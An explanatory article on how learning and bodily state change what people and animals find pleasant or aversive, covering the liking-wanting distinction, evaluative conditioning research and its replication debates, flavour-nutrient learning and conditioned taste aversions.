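# How Learning and Bodily Change Alter What Is Pleasant or Aversive, and Whether Preferences Stay Stable

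## What does it mean to find something pleasant or aversive?

Pleasant things attract people and animals, and aversive things repel them. Psychologists call this good-or-bad quality *valence*. Some likes and dislikes are present at birth. A newborn relaxes and sucks when a drop of sugar solution touches its tongue, and gapes at a drop of bitter quinine. Many others change over a lifetime. Someone who found coffee undrinkable at ten may look forward to it at thirty, one bout of food poisoning can make someone dislike oysters, and water tastes far better after a long run. Some of these changes come from learning and others from the state of the body, and an observer often can't tell which.

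The question is difficult partly because learning theorists, food scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers use "like", "want" and "prefer" in different ways. The example of a glass of salt water is enough to show that these terms differ in meaning.

### A glass of salt water

When someone drinks salt water, the *stimulus* is the liquid, whose salt concentration we can measure without anyone tasting it. The *sensation* is how it tastes to that person. *Liking* is the pleasure they take in the taste while it is in the mouth, and disliking is its opposite. *Wanting* is the motivation to drink, which can begin before the first sip, when they see the glass or something associated with it. A *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another. A person with a preference between salt water and plain water regularly chooses the same one when offered both.

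Suppose a woman refuses a salty drink on Monday but drinks it on Friday. Her sensation may have changed because she has caught a cold and the drink tastes weaker. Or it may taste just as salty but have become pleasant because her body is short of salt, a shift physiologists call *alliesthesia*. Or the glass may now stand beside something she associates with drinking, and she reaches for it although she enjoys it no more than before. In that case her wanting has changed but her liking has not. Or only her preference may have changed, if she finds the taste as nasty as ever and feels no urge to drink it, but a doctor has told her to. An observer who recorded only whether she drank it could not tell these cases apart.

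The distinction between liking and wanting is the least obvious of these. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the University of Michigan neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed the two necessarily went together. He now puts both words in quotation marks when he means basic brain processes that may or may not reach awareness. "Wanting" in this sense is a surge of attraction that a cue triggers, whereas deliberate wanting involves remembering what something was like and planning to get it. The two kinds of wanting usually agree, but an addict can sincerely want to stop taking a drug and still feel its pull.

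### Learning what to expect

People and animals learn much of what they want or avoid, and psychologists distinguish two kinds of learning. In *Pavlovian* learning, a cue predicts an outcome. If a blue lamp lights up shortly before every sip of salt water, the lamp alone will in time make the drinker lean forward or pull a face. In *instrumental* learning, an action produces the outcome, as when the drinker presses a button to fill the glass. The difference is that in the Pavlovian case the water comes even if the drinker does nothing. Daily life mixes the two, since a person who walks to the kitchen for a drink acts instrumentally and passes many Pavlovian cues on the way.

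Both kinds of learning involve a reward and a prediction of it. *Reward*, in the technical sense, is the immediate signal that an event is good or bad, so it can be negative. *Learned value* is the prediction of that signal which a cue or an action has come to carry. A simple textbook rule connects them:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward the learner expected. Suppose the salt water is unpleasant, with a reward of −1, the lamp's value starts at 0, and the learning rate is one half. The lamp's value falls to −0.5 after one sip, −0.75 after two, and −0.875 after three. If the water then becomes pleasant, with a reward of +1, the next sip produces a large prediction error and raises the lamp's value to just above zero. Under this rule, the lamp's value cannot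 change until the drinker tastes the water again.

Wanting is distinct from this number. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* draws on recordings from the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain's reward circuitry, in animals that had learned a series of cues for a reward. The cells normally responded most to the first cue, which carried the most information about what was coming. Amphetamine shifted the response towards a later cue and left the response to the reward unchanged. The drug seems to have changed how strongly a cue attracted the animals without first changing what they had learned from it.

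### Ratings, faces, choices and effort

Nobody can measure liking directly in the brain, so researchers use indirect measures. In *Pleasures of the brain*, Berridge (2001) compares several and concludes that none suits every question.

The obvious method is to ask the drinker to sip the salt water and mark a scale from "extremely unpleasant" to "extremely pleasant". This comes closer than any other measure to what the drinker feels, but it needs a drinker who can talk, and it records only what that person notices or can reconstruct. Berridge describes an experiment in which researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at thirsty people, too briefly for them to see consciously, and then offered them a fruit drink. People shown happy faces poured more, drank more and would pay more than people shown neutral ones, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Their mood ratings did not change.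 Berridge takes this as evidence of an emotional reaction without a feeling. It is at least evidence that mood ratings can miss something that drives behaviour, though pouring and paying are closer to wanting than to liking.

Infants cannot rate tastes on a scale, but researchers can measure their facial expressions. *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017) describes how researchers go through video frame by frame and count separate muscle movements, such as a wrinkled nose, a raised lip or a gape. Rats make comparable movements. *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli* (Grill, 2014) reviews the *taste reactivity test*, which Grill and Ralph Norgren devised in the 1970s. They delivered tiny amounts of liquid through a fine tube into the rat's mouth and filmed its reactions. Sugar produced rhythmic tongue movements and swallowing,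 while quinine produced gapes and other movements that expel the liquid. Because the rat need not approach or choose anything, the test largely excludes the influence of wanting.

These faces follow pleasantness more than taste quality. Berridge notes that an infant may react to mildly salty water much as it does to mildly sweet water, and to very salty water much as it does to something sour or bitter. The method is weakest for salt, however. Forestell and Mennella cite a study in which newborns made no distinctive face at a strong salt solution, and a preference for salt appears only by about six months. A blank face may mean that the infant does not mind the taste or can hardly detect it, and as *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking* points out, the usual tests have trouble distinguishing the two.

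Choice and intake are easier to record, since researchers can offer two bottles and measure how much an animal drinks from each, but they don't show why it drank more from one. In a 1983 experiment that Grill recounts, he and his colleagues gave rats a new sugary taste, followed by either lithium chloride, which causes nausea, lactose, which upsets the lower gut, or a shock to the feet. All three groups then avoided the sugar to about the same degree, but only the lithium rats gaped at it. The others went on licking and swallowing like rats with no bad experience, as if the taste were still good but no longer safe. Judged by intake alone, all three groups would have seemed to find the taste aversive.

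The opposite mismatch can also occur. Forestell and Mennella report that infants who ate green beans on eight days came to eat more of them, but those who had the beans alone grimaced as much as before. Only infants who got peaches after the beans showed less distaste. In *Licking microstructure behavior classifies a spectrum of emotional states in mice*, Salalha, Holzman and colleagues (2025) argue that total consumption is too coarse a measure to distinguish emotional states, so they analyse the pattern of licks instead.

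The remaining measure is effort, meaning how many times the drinker will press the button for one more sip. This comes closest to measuring wanting, but it also depends on how much the animal minds the work. *Putting desire on a budget* reviews experiments that show this with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When food took little or no work to get, changes in dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred. When the better food took work, more dopamine made them work harder for it. A rat that stops pressing a lever for salt water may therefore like the water as much as before but find the pressing too much trouble.

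### An experiment that separated liking from wanting

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes a problem with that view. Repeated drug use can make dopamine systems more reactive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy their drugs more and need less of them, which is not what happens in addiction.

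Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, tested the two ideas together. They first taught rats to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three pellets followed, 50 times in all. A comparison group got the same number of lights and pellets, but at unrelated times. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the forebrain. On other days, the same rats received an injection without the drug. During the test, the light came on every few minutes regardless of the rats' pressing. No sugar came, so a burst of pressing could not be a response to the pleasure of a pellet just eaten.

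The light alone made the rats press the sugar lever more. Wyvell and Berridge report that with amphetamine, the increase was up to 400 percent while the light was on. When the light went off, pressing fell back, although the drug was still in the brain. In the comparison group, for which the light predicted nothing, the light did not change the drug's effect.

To test whether the sugar also tasted better, the researchers gave the same doses to other rats, ran a bittersweet mixture of sugar and quinine into their mouths and filmed them. An observer who did not know the doses scored the film in slow motion. Positive reactions did not rise at any dose and, if anything, fell slightly. More dopamine had made a cue for sugar far more motivating without making the sugar taste better.

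A null result from the 11 rats in that final analysis would be weak evidence by itself, but morphine at a similar site had increased positive reactions to sugar in earlier work, so the test could have detected an increase. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) reports a similar result in mice. Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine by 70 percent ran to a sweet reward more directly than normal mice but showed no more liking for it. Conversely, Berridge reports that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food but still reacted normally to sweetness.

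Measures of liking don't all agree. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor shorten the bursts in which rats lick sugar water, much as diluting the sugar does, and *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* treats this as a sign of blunted pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* counters that licking also reflects wanting, because the animal has to approach and drink. That is reasonable, but it assumes that facial reactions are a purer measure of liking, which is part of what is in dispute. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises a different reservation, that wanting normally works through reward value and the cases where it separates from liking often involve artificial interference with dopamine, such as injecting amphetamine into the brain. The amphetamine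 experiment shows that liking and wanting can separate, but it provides little evidence about how often they do so in ordinary eating.

### Do the faces show felt pleasure?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that any rat enjoyed anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose position Berridge sets out, holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, that speech is the only dependable evidence of one, and that animals and infants may react without feeling. Some anatomical evidence supports him. Grill and Norgren found that rats with a disconnected forebrain still made the usual faces in response to tastes, and Forestell and Mennella report much the same of infants born without a cerebrum. If the hindbrain can produce these faces by itself, they hardly prove that a rat or infant is enjoying the sugar. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, though sympathetic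 to the idea that animals have feelings, also grants that there is currently no reliable access to what they feel.

Berridge replies that LeDoux applies a double standard, since nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either and science seldom deals in certainty. He also claims less than LeDoux supposes, because his "liking" is a process that normally contributes to conscious pleasure but can occur without it. The better part of his reply is empirical. An intact animal's facial reactions are not fixed reflexes. Grill found that rats gape at sugar, as they would at quinine, once nausea has followed it. In an earlier study, Berridge found that a full stomach reduced rats' positive reactions to sweetness and that 48 hours without food increased them, which resembles what hungry and sated people say about sweet tastes. When researchers gave people drugs that block dopamine, or diets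 that lower it, the volunteers rated food, cocaine or heroin as pleasant as before but wanted less of it. These volunteers could describe their feelings, and their reports matched the pattern found in rats.

This makes the faces good evidence of valence, but what the animal experiences, if anything, remains an open question. Saying that a rat likes salt water describes only how its brain evaluates the taste.

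When someone reports that a person or an animal has come to like salt water, we should ask three questions. The first is whether the sensation, the liking, the wanting or only the choice changed, and whether the researchers used a measure that let them tell these apart. The second is whether the cause was a pairing with something else, a change in the body, or a new belief about what the water does. The third is whether the change lasts.

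## How does pairing change what is liked?

*Evaluative conditioning* is a form of Pavlovian learning in which liking for one stimulus changes because it was paired with another. For example, a song that played throughout a good holiday can stay pleasant for years, and advertisers photograph cars in front of mountains in the hope that viewers who like the mountains will like the cars more.

### The standard experiment

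A participant rates a set of pictures, and the researchers keep the ones she neither likes nor dislikes. She then watches a series of slides in which one of these pictures always appears with a smiling face and another always appears with an angry face. When she rates the pictures again, she typically rates the first higher than the second (Schmidt and De Houwer, 2012). She has to rate each picture by itself because the picture must have acquired a meaning of its own (Walther, Weil and Langer, 2011). If the smiling face were still on the screen, her rating might only reflect the face.

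The effect is moderate. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies and found an average d of 0.52 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). The statistic d is a difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.52 means the two pictures end up about ten points apart.

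The results behind that average vary widely. Hofmann and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to sampling error. The effect was stronger when participants knew which picture had gone with which partner, and when the partner stayed on the screen long enough to be seen consciously. It was also stronger in participants' own ratings than in *implicit* measures, which gauge liking indirectly, for instance through reaction times. It was weaker after extinction, in which participants repeatedly saw the picture without its partner.

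Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed meta-analytic data and found that unpleasant partners had no more influence than pleasant ones, although people usually learn faster from bad events. They suggest that bad things have more impact in ordinary life because they are rare, whereas experimenters usually show equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant partners.

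Existing attitudes are harder to shift than neutral ones. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combines 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants in studies that used pairing to change attitudes or behaviour people already had. The average effect was g = 0.21 (g is d with a correction for small samples), or about four points on the same 100-point scale. The effect was smaller when researchers waited before measuring it, and there were some signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures. The two averages are not a fair comparison of older and newer research, because a smoker or a chocolate lover has years of experience that a participant looking at an unfamiliar face lacks. But pairing meant to change established tastes will probably have an effect nearer the lower average.

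### Do participants merely guess what the experimenter wants?

Someone who has seen a dull picture appear beside smiling faces twenty times may guess what the researchers hope to find and rate the picture higher to please them, even though she likes it no more than before. Psychologists call this *demand compliance*, and it is a serious worry because the field relies so heavily on ratings.

The simplest check is to ask participants what they thought the experiment was about and exclude those who guessed its aim. *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, which tried to give people a more negative attitude to chocolate, used this check. Few participants had guessed the aim, and excluding them did not change the pattern of results. However, the check relies on participants' candour, and someone eager to please may deny having guessed.

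Compliance should make the effect larger in ratings than in implicit measures, which are harder to fake. Hofmann and colleagues found this pattern, but it could also arise because implicit measures tend to be noisier, which makes any effect look smaller. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* reports larger effects on implicit measures, which would be hard to explain if compliance were the main cause.

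In *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, patients saw unfamiliar, neutral faces next to faces they liked or disliked. Their ratings of the neutral faces rose after pairing with liked faces and fell after pairing with disliked ones. When asked to pick out each face's partner, they were right 24.4 percent of the time, which was no better than guessing. Patients who cannot remember which faces went together would have difficulty guessing the study's hypothesis and rating the faces to fit it.

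Compliance probably inflates some results, but it is unlikely to produce all of them. The effect is stronger among people who noticed the pairs, which could be because noticing is necessary for learning. It could also be because only people who noticed the pairs could guess the experiment's aim, and some of them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### A rule for learning from pairings

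The number of pairings matters as well. Walther and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect grew with each pairing and levelled off after about 20. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that produces a curve of this shape:

V becomes V + a(L − V)

This is the rule for the lamp and the salt water in other symbols. V is how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, a is the learning rate, and L, the most that the outcome can support, takes the place of the reward. Suppose V starts at 0, a is 0.3 and L is 1. Three pairings then give:

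- first pairing: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30
- second pairing: 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51
- third pairing: 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.66 (rounded)

The gains shrink from 0.30 to 0.21 to about 0.15, because each pairing surprises the learner less than the one before. After ten pairings V is 0.97, so further pairings add almost nothing. With a lower learning rate, about 0.15, the curve would flatten at around 20 pairings instead.

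In Rescorla and Wagner's full version, when several cues occur together, the learner subtracts the sum of their predictions from L. If a bell already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a light, the difference is zero and the animal learns nothing about the light. This effect, called *blocking*, explains why two things can occur together many times without any learning if something else already predicts the outcome.

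However, V is a prediction, and a cue can predict something without being liked. A commuter can learn that a chime comes before each train without growing fond of the chime. Liking also seems to follow different rules. In the picture experiment, the two pictures can appear at the same moment, so neither signals that the other is coming. *Associative learning of likes and dislikes* (2001), a review of 25 years of research, cites evidence that evaluative conditioning can occur where other kinds of Pavlovian learning fail. It is therefore doubtful that the rule explains liking, although it explains well why later pairings add less than earlier ones.

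### Flavours and calories

A flavor can be paired with something the learner neither sees nor tastes. The American psychologist Anthony Sclafani and his colleagues showed this in rats by passing a tube directly into the stomach. The rat gets two unsweetened drinks that are about equally palatable, such as cherry and grape. A pump sends a nutrient solution through the tube whenever the rat drinks cherry, and water whenever it drinks grape. After several sessions the researchers offer both drinks together, and the rat drinks far more cherry.

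*Learning of food preferences*, a review of this research, reports that pairing a flavour with nutrients delivered by stomach tube produces a preference for that flavour, whether the nutrients are a complete liquid diet or carbohydrate, fat or protein alone. The pairing can even turn an innate aversion to a bitter or sour taste into a strong preference. In an ordinary meal, calories arrive with sweetness or creaminess, and an animal can learn to prefer an almond aroma because it came with the taste of sugar. The stomach tube rules out this explanation because the nutrients bypass the mouth. The rat learns that the flavour precedes nourishment, which psychologists call *flavour-nutrient learning*.

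*Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* tested whether animals would come to prefer a flavour just by getting used to it. One group received glucose in the gut after one flavour and MDG, a glucose-like molecule that the body cannot use as fuel, after the other. These animals increasingly licked for the flavour paired with glucose. Six others followed the same schedule but received only water in the gut after either flavour. Their preference for the corresponding flavour was 46 percent both before and after training, so familiarity alone did not appear to change it, though six animals is a small group.

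The rat's choice does not show that it enjoys the taste of cherry more than before, because it might drink cherry only as a means to calories. *Learning of food preferences* also describes mice that licked a dry spout or pressed a lever when the only consequence was an infusion of sugar or fat into the stomach, so animals evidently value the nutrient itself.

Experiments on people have produced weaker and less consistent results, perhaps because they are hard to run. The procedure in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity* took six days. Participants fasted for eight to ten hours, then came to the laboratory, tasted yoghurt drinks in six unusual flavours, including tamarind, lychee and cashew, and rated how novel each was. They then did four days of conditioning at home and returned for a final test.

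Each precaution addresses a problem that hardly arises in rat experiments. A laboratory rat has eaten little but chow, whereas an adult has eaten thousands of meals and already associates most flavours with something, so researchers need unfamiliar ones. The rat may drink the flavour for hours each day, but the human participant gets only a handful of servings and eats ordinary meals in between, which makes it harder to connect any one flavour with its calories. People also usually swallow the nutrient, so they experience its taste and texture. Their beliefs about which foods are healthy or fattening may also counteract signals from the gut. Because human experiments differ from rat experiments in all these ways at once, it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

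### When the partner becomes unpleasant

Suppose our participant comes to like a neutral face because it appeared beside the face of a man she found charming. She then learns that the man is cruel. When researchers ask her to rate the neutral face again, she tends to like it less, even though she hasn't seen it since and nothing unpleasant ever happened while she was looking at it.

Frank Baeyens and colleagues reported this effect, called *revaluation*, in 1992, and other researchers have since found it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain it, because the face was absent when the participant came to like the man less. She must have learned a link between the face and the man as well as a good feeling about the face, so her liking for the face depends partly on what she thinks of him now. This kind of liking can disappear without any new experience of the thing itself. Researchers can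 also reverse it more directly by pairing the face with something unpleasant, a procedure called *counterconditioning*.

Revaluation may not work after very long training. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* describes animals that learned to prefer a flavour because it came with a palatable taste. Letting animals have their fill of such a taste normally makes it less appealing, but after extensive exposure, the preference for the flavour resisted this treatment. The preference no longer seemed to depend on the current value of the taste. Most laboratory experiments on people are far too short to show whether human likings become resistant in the same way.

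### Automatic association or conscious belief?

Psychologists disagree about what happens in the participant's mind during the pairings. On the *propositional* view, she notices that the picture keeps appearing with pleasant faces and concludes that it is probably good. On the *associative* view, seeing the two together links them in memory whether or not she notices. *Dual-process* theories hold that both can happen. One of the best known is the associative-propositional evaluation model, which Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018) apply to these experiments in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*.

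Both explanations are consistent with revaluation. If the participant believes that the face belongs with the man, bad news about him gives her a reason to think less of the face. If her memory merely links the two, the face brings the man to mind, along with her new dislike of him.

A better test is whether pairing works on people who are unaware of it. The propositional view implies that it cannot, since people cannot form beliefs about pairs they have not noticed. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, paired pictures with pleasant or unpleasant sounds. In two experiments, participants' liking changed for pictures shown for a full second but not for pictures shown too briefly to see properly. Experiments that placed the pictures at the edge of vision, or kept participants busy with a second task, have also largely failed to find an effect without awareness.

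The dementia patients are a weak counterexample. Healthy participants in the same study also failed to identify the partners, with 31 percent correct, so the memory test may have been too hard for anyone. Poor memory at the end of an experiment is also not evidence that someone was unaware of the pairs at the time, because a patient may notice a pair, form an impression of the face, and keep that impression after forgetting the pair a few minutes later. Earlier research does suggest that the effect depends on what people remember of the pairings when they rate the picture, and Richter's *The Role of Episodic Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* takes this research as its starting point.

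### The surveillance task

The most influential evidence for learning without awareness comes from an experiment that Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Participants watched a stream of images and words and pressed a key whenever a particular cartoon character appeared. Among the other items, one Pokémon always appeared with something positive and another with something negative. Participants later preferred the first Pokémon, even if they could not report the pairings. Olson and Fazio explain this as *misattribution*, in which participants mistake the pleasant feeling produced by the positive image for a reaction to the Pokémon.

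Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment with 1,478 participants in 12 laboratories, using a protocol that Olson and Fazio had approved. The 23 earlier studies gave an average effect of g = 0.20, but this fell to 0.07, no longer distinguishable from zero, after a correction for unpublished failures. Most of those studies were also too small. Their median chance of detecting an effect the size of the replication's was 14 percent, yet 48 percent of them had reported an effect.

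Each participant watched 430 slides, each shown for 1.5 seconds. Forty of them showed the critical pairs, with each of the two Pokémon appearing 20 times with its kind of partner. After filling in two unrelated questionnaires, participants chose as quickly as they could between pairs of images. Finally, they answered questions about what they had noticed. The researchers removed everyone who counted as aware and looked for a preference among the rest, once for each of four definitions of "aware".

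| Who counted as aware | Participants left | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly (Olson and Fazio's definition) | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Said yes when asked whether such pairings had occurred | 755 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Said yes and also identified both Pokémon correctly | 1,060 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |

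The effect was statistically significant only under Olson and Fazio's own definition. But the four estimates did not differ significantly from one another, and the two sides have argued over that ever since.

In a reply that Moran and colleagues printed with the results, Olson and Fazio called the outcome an unqualified replication. They pointed out that the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under their definition of awareness, and in 10, 9 and 11 under the other three. They also objected that the stricter definitions could exclude people who really were unaware. A participant who likes one Pokémon without knowing why may use that liking to guess correctly when asked which one appeared with pleasant images. They argued that the size of the effect in one procedure is weak evidence of whether the mechanism exists, since misattribution depends on how easily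 people confuse the source of their feeling.

Some of the replication's contributors disagreed. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Olson and Fazio's definition counted people as unaware if they had noticed only one of the two pairings, had mixed up the two Pokémon, or had mentioned pairings without saying which were pleasant. When they analysed these 333 people separately, the effect was 0.36, about as large as the 0.31 among the 110 who were fully aware. Among the 1,007 who had reported no pairing, it was 0.05. The apparent effect in "unaware" people therefore came mainly from people who had noticed something. Among the 665 participants whom none of the four definitions classed as aware, the effect was 0.00.

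This is the better reading of the data, though it has weak points. If conscious belief drives the effect, people who noticed the pairings but mixed up the two Pokémon should prefer the wrong one, so it is odd to count them as support for a conscious explanation. Olson and Fazio's objection about guessing also applies to the strictest analysis, because two of its four definitions rely on questions that describe possible pairings. The objection is much weaker against the second definition, which uses open questions with no suggested answers, and under that definition the effect was already indistinguishable from zero.

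Their argument from direction is stronger than it may look, because if there were no effect, ten or more of 12 laboratories would show results in the predicted direction only about 2 percent of the time. But a few participants who noticed the pairings and did not mention them would produce the same pattern, and the awareness questions were poor enough to miss them. Kurdi and colleagues found that nearly half of all participants were classified inconsistently across the four definitions of awareness. Under the second definition, the share of participants counted as aware ranged from 15 percent in one laboratory to 74 percent in another.

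The replication therefore does not rule out a very small effect without awareness, and Kurdi and colleagues accept that such learning may occur under other conditions. Moran and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need 8,723 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.03. There is much stronger evidence that pairing influences people who notice it.

People who notice a pairing may still be unable to resist its effect. A viewer may see that an advertiser has put a car in front of a mountain and still like the car a little more. The most important open questions, according to the review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), include how much control people have once they have noticed a pairing and how much these effects matter in everyday life.

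## Can one coincidence create a lasting aversion?

Participants in picture experiments usually see many pairings, and their ratings still change only a little. Yet people often say that one bad experience put them off something for good. In *The Passions of the Soul*, the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes discusses people who cannot bear the smell of roses or the presence of a cat. He suggests that roses may have given such a person a severe headache in the cradle, or that a cat may have terrified him without anyone noticing. The aversion then lasts for life, although the person remembers nothing of the event.

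In *Of the Association of Ideas*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke describes a man who once ate too much honey and now feels sick when anyone mentions it. The man knows how his aversion began, but Locke adds that if he had overeaten honey as a child, he would have the same symptoms and think he was born with them. Experiments support Locke's example much better than Descartes's, because animals learn to connect a flavour with sickness unusually fast.

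### How a taste aversion forms

Psychologists call the honey eater's reaction a *conditioned taste aversion*, a learned dislike of a flavour that was followed by illness. An animal eats something with an unfamiliar flavour, falls ill minutes or hours later, and recovers. The next time it encounters that flavour, it refuses the food.

The American psychologist John Garcia came across the effect in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation, according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015). Irradiated rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but drank normally from glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he and his colleagues sweetened the chamber water with saccharin, the rats drank much less.

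This was controversial because a single pairing could produce a strong aversion, even when the illness came long after the taste. Rats learned to avoid flavours they had tasted hours before they became ill. In most conditioning experiments, a gap of more than a few seconds between cue and outcome slows learning considerably (Bernstein, 1994, *Development of food aversions during illness*).

An aversion can form even when the food did not cause the illness. Ilene Bernstein and a colleague gave rats with tumours an unfamiliar diet for ten days. The rats ate less and less, and a preference test then showed that they strongly disliked the diet. When they could choose another food, they ate nearly twice as much. Healthy rats on the same diet did not come to dislike it.

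Many treatments that cause no nausea can make an animal avoid a food, but nausea seems to matter for whether the food tastes bad. In a survey Bernstein describes, people whose food allergies made them nauseous said they disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores also avoided the food, but they liked it as much as ever and wished they could eat it. This matches Grill's finding that rats gaped at sugar after lithium but not after a shock.

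### Why taste goes with sickness

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested whether animals learn to avoid any cue that comes before a bad experience. Each time a rat licked a drinking spout, it tasted flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill from radiation or a lithium salt, and others received a shock to the feet. After several sessions, the researchers tested the rats with flavoured water alone and with plain water that set off the light and noise.

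The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

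The original experiment had no control groups. In 1976 Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out that the rats might not have learned any special connection. Illness might make a rat temporarily warier of all tastes, and shock might make it warier of lights and noises. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. The effect of shock was gone within five minutes and that of illness within six hours.

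To exclude these effects, Miller and Domjan gave each rat only one pairing but exposed it to both punishments. A rat licked a spout and either tasted saccharin or saw a flash of light, and then received lithium or a shock. The next day it received the other punishment. By the test four days later, all these rats had been both ill and shocked, and differed only in what had followed the cue. Rats that had tasted saccharin before the illness, or seen the light before the shock, almost completely stopped drinking when they met that cue again. The other two combinations had no detectable effect.

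The usual explanation for this pattern is evolutionary. Animals can be poisoned by what they swallow, which they can identify by taste, whereas they usually see, hear or feel whatever injures them from outside. But adult rats might also have learned from experience that stomach upsets follow meals. Domjan and a colleague therefore tested one-day-old pups. Because the pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of light and noise. The pups already associated taste with illness and texture with shock. They had had little time to learn this from experience, so much of the tendency is probably inborn.

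The limit is not absolute, since rats can learn to avoid a taste that precedes a shock under other conditions, as Grill's rats did. Although the finding is well known, Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full comparison, seven of them from his own group or Garcia's.

### Ice cream before chemotherapy

*Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy* (Bernstein, 1978) was the first experimental test of taste aversions in people. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes her method. Her patients were already receiving drugs that caused nausea or vomiting, so she could study the effects of illness without making anyone ill. Before treatment, some patients, chosen at random, ate Mapletoff, an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, while others played with a toy. A third group ate Mapletoff before chemotherapy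 that did not upset the stomach.

Weeks later, the patients who had eaten Mapletoff ice cream before becoming ill tended to choose a toy over more of it. Those who had played with a toy before the same drugs ate the ice cream happily, so chemotherapy alone had not put patients off ice cream. Those who had eaten it before the gentler treatment were also happy to have it again, so the first group had not simply grown tired of the flavour. This second comparison is somewhat weaker because patients on different drugs may also have differed in other ways.

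Months after the single pairing, Bernstein tested whether the ill patients had lost their appetite for ice cream in general. She offered patients in all groups a choice between Mapletoff and another unusual ice cream, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had been ill after Mapletoff ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but avoided Mapletoff. She and a colleague later obtained similar results with adult patients. One coincidence can therefore produce an aversion that lasts for months, though these results don't show whether such aversions last for years.

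### Does it help to know the real cause?

Bernstein reports that adult chemotherapy patients develop strong aversions to food even though they know that the drug, not the food, made them sick. People who know they had stomach flu also develop such aversions. Locke describes a similar case, in which an agonising operation cured a man of madness. The man remained grateful all his life to the person who had operated on him, but could never bear the sight of him. Locke thought that reason could not undo such a connection, though time sometimes could.

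Rats acquire taste aversions even when researchers keep them completely anaesthetised while giving them the toxin and afterwards, so the learning can hardly depend on the animal working out what made it ill. Evaluative conditioning with pictures, by contrast, has little or no effect on people who do not notice the pairings.

The patients Bernstein describes knew what had made them ill and came to dislike the food anyway, so knowing the cause is not enough to prevent an aversion, though it might still weaken one. To measure that, researchers would have to compare patients who knew the cause with patients who wrongly suspected the food, and misleading sick people about this would be hard to justify.

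### Why familiar foods are safer

Nausea is less likely to put an animal off familiar food than new food, so repeated illness need not leave it with nothing to eat. In another of Bernstein's experiments, small pumps released lithium chloride, which causes nausea, into rats for eight days. Rats on a new diet ate much less and came to avoid it, but rats on their usual chow were hardly affected.

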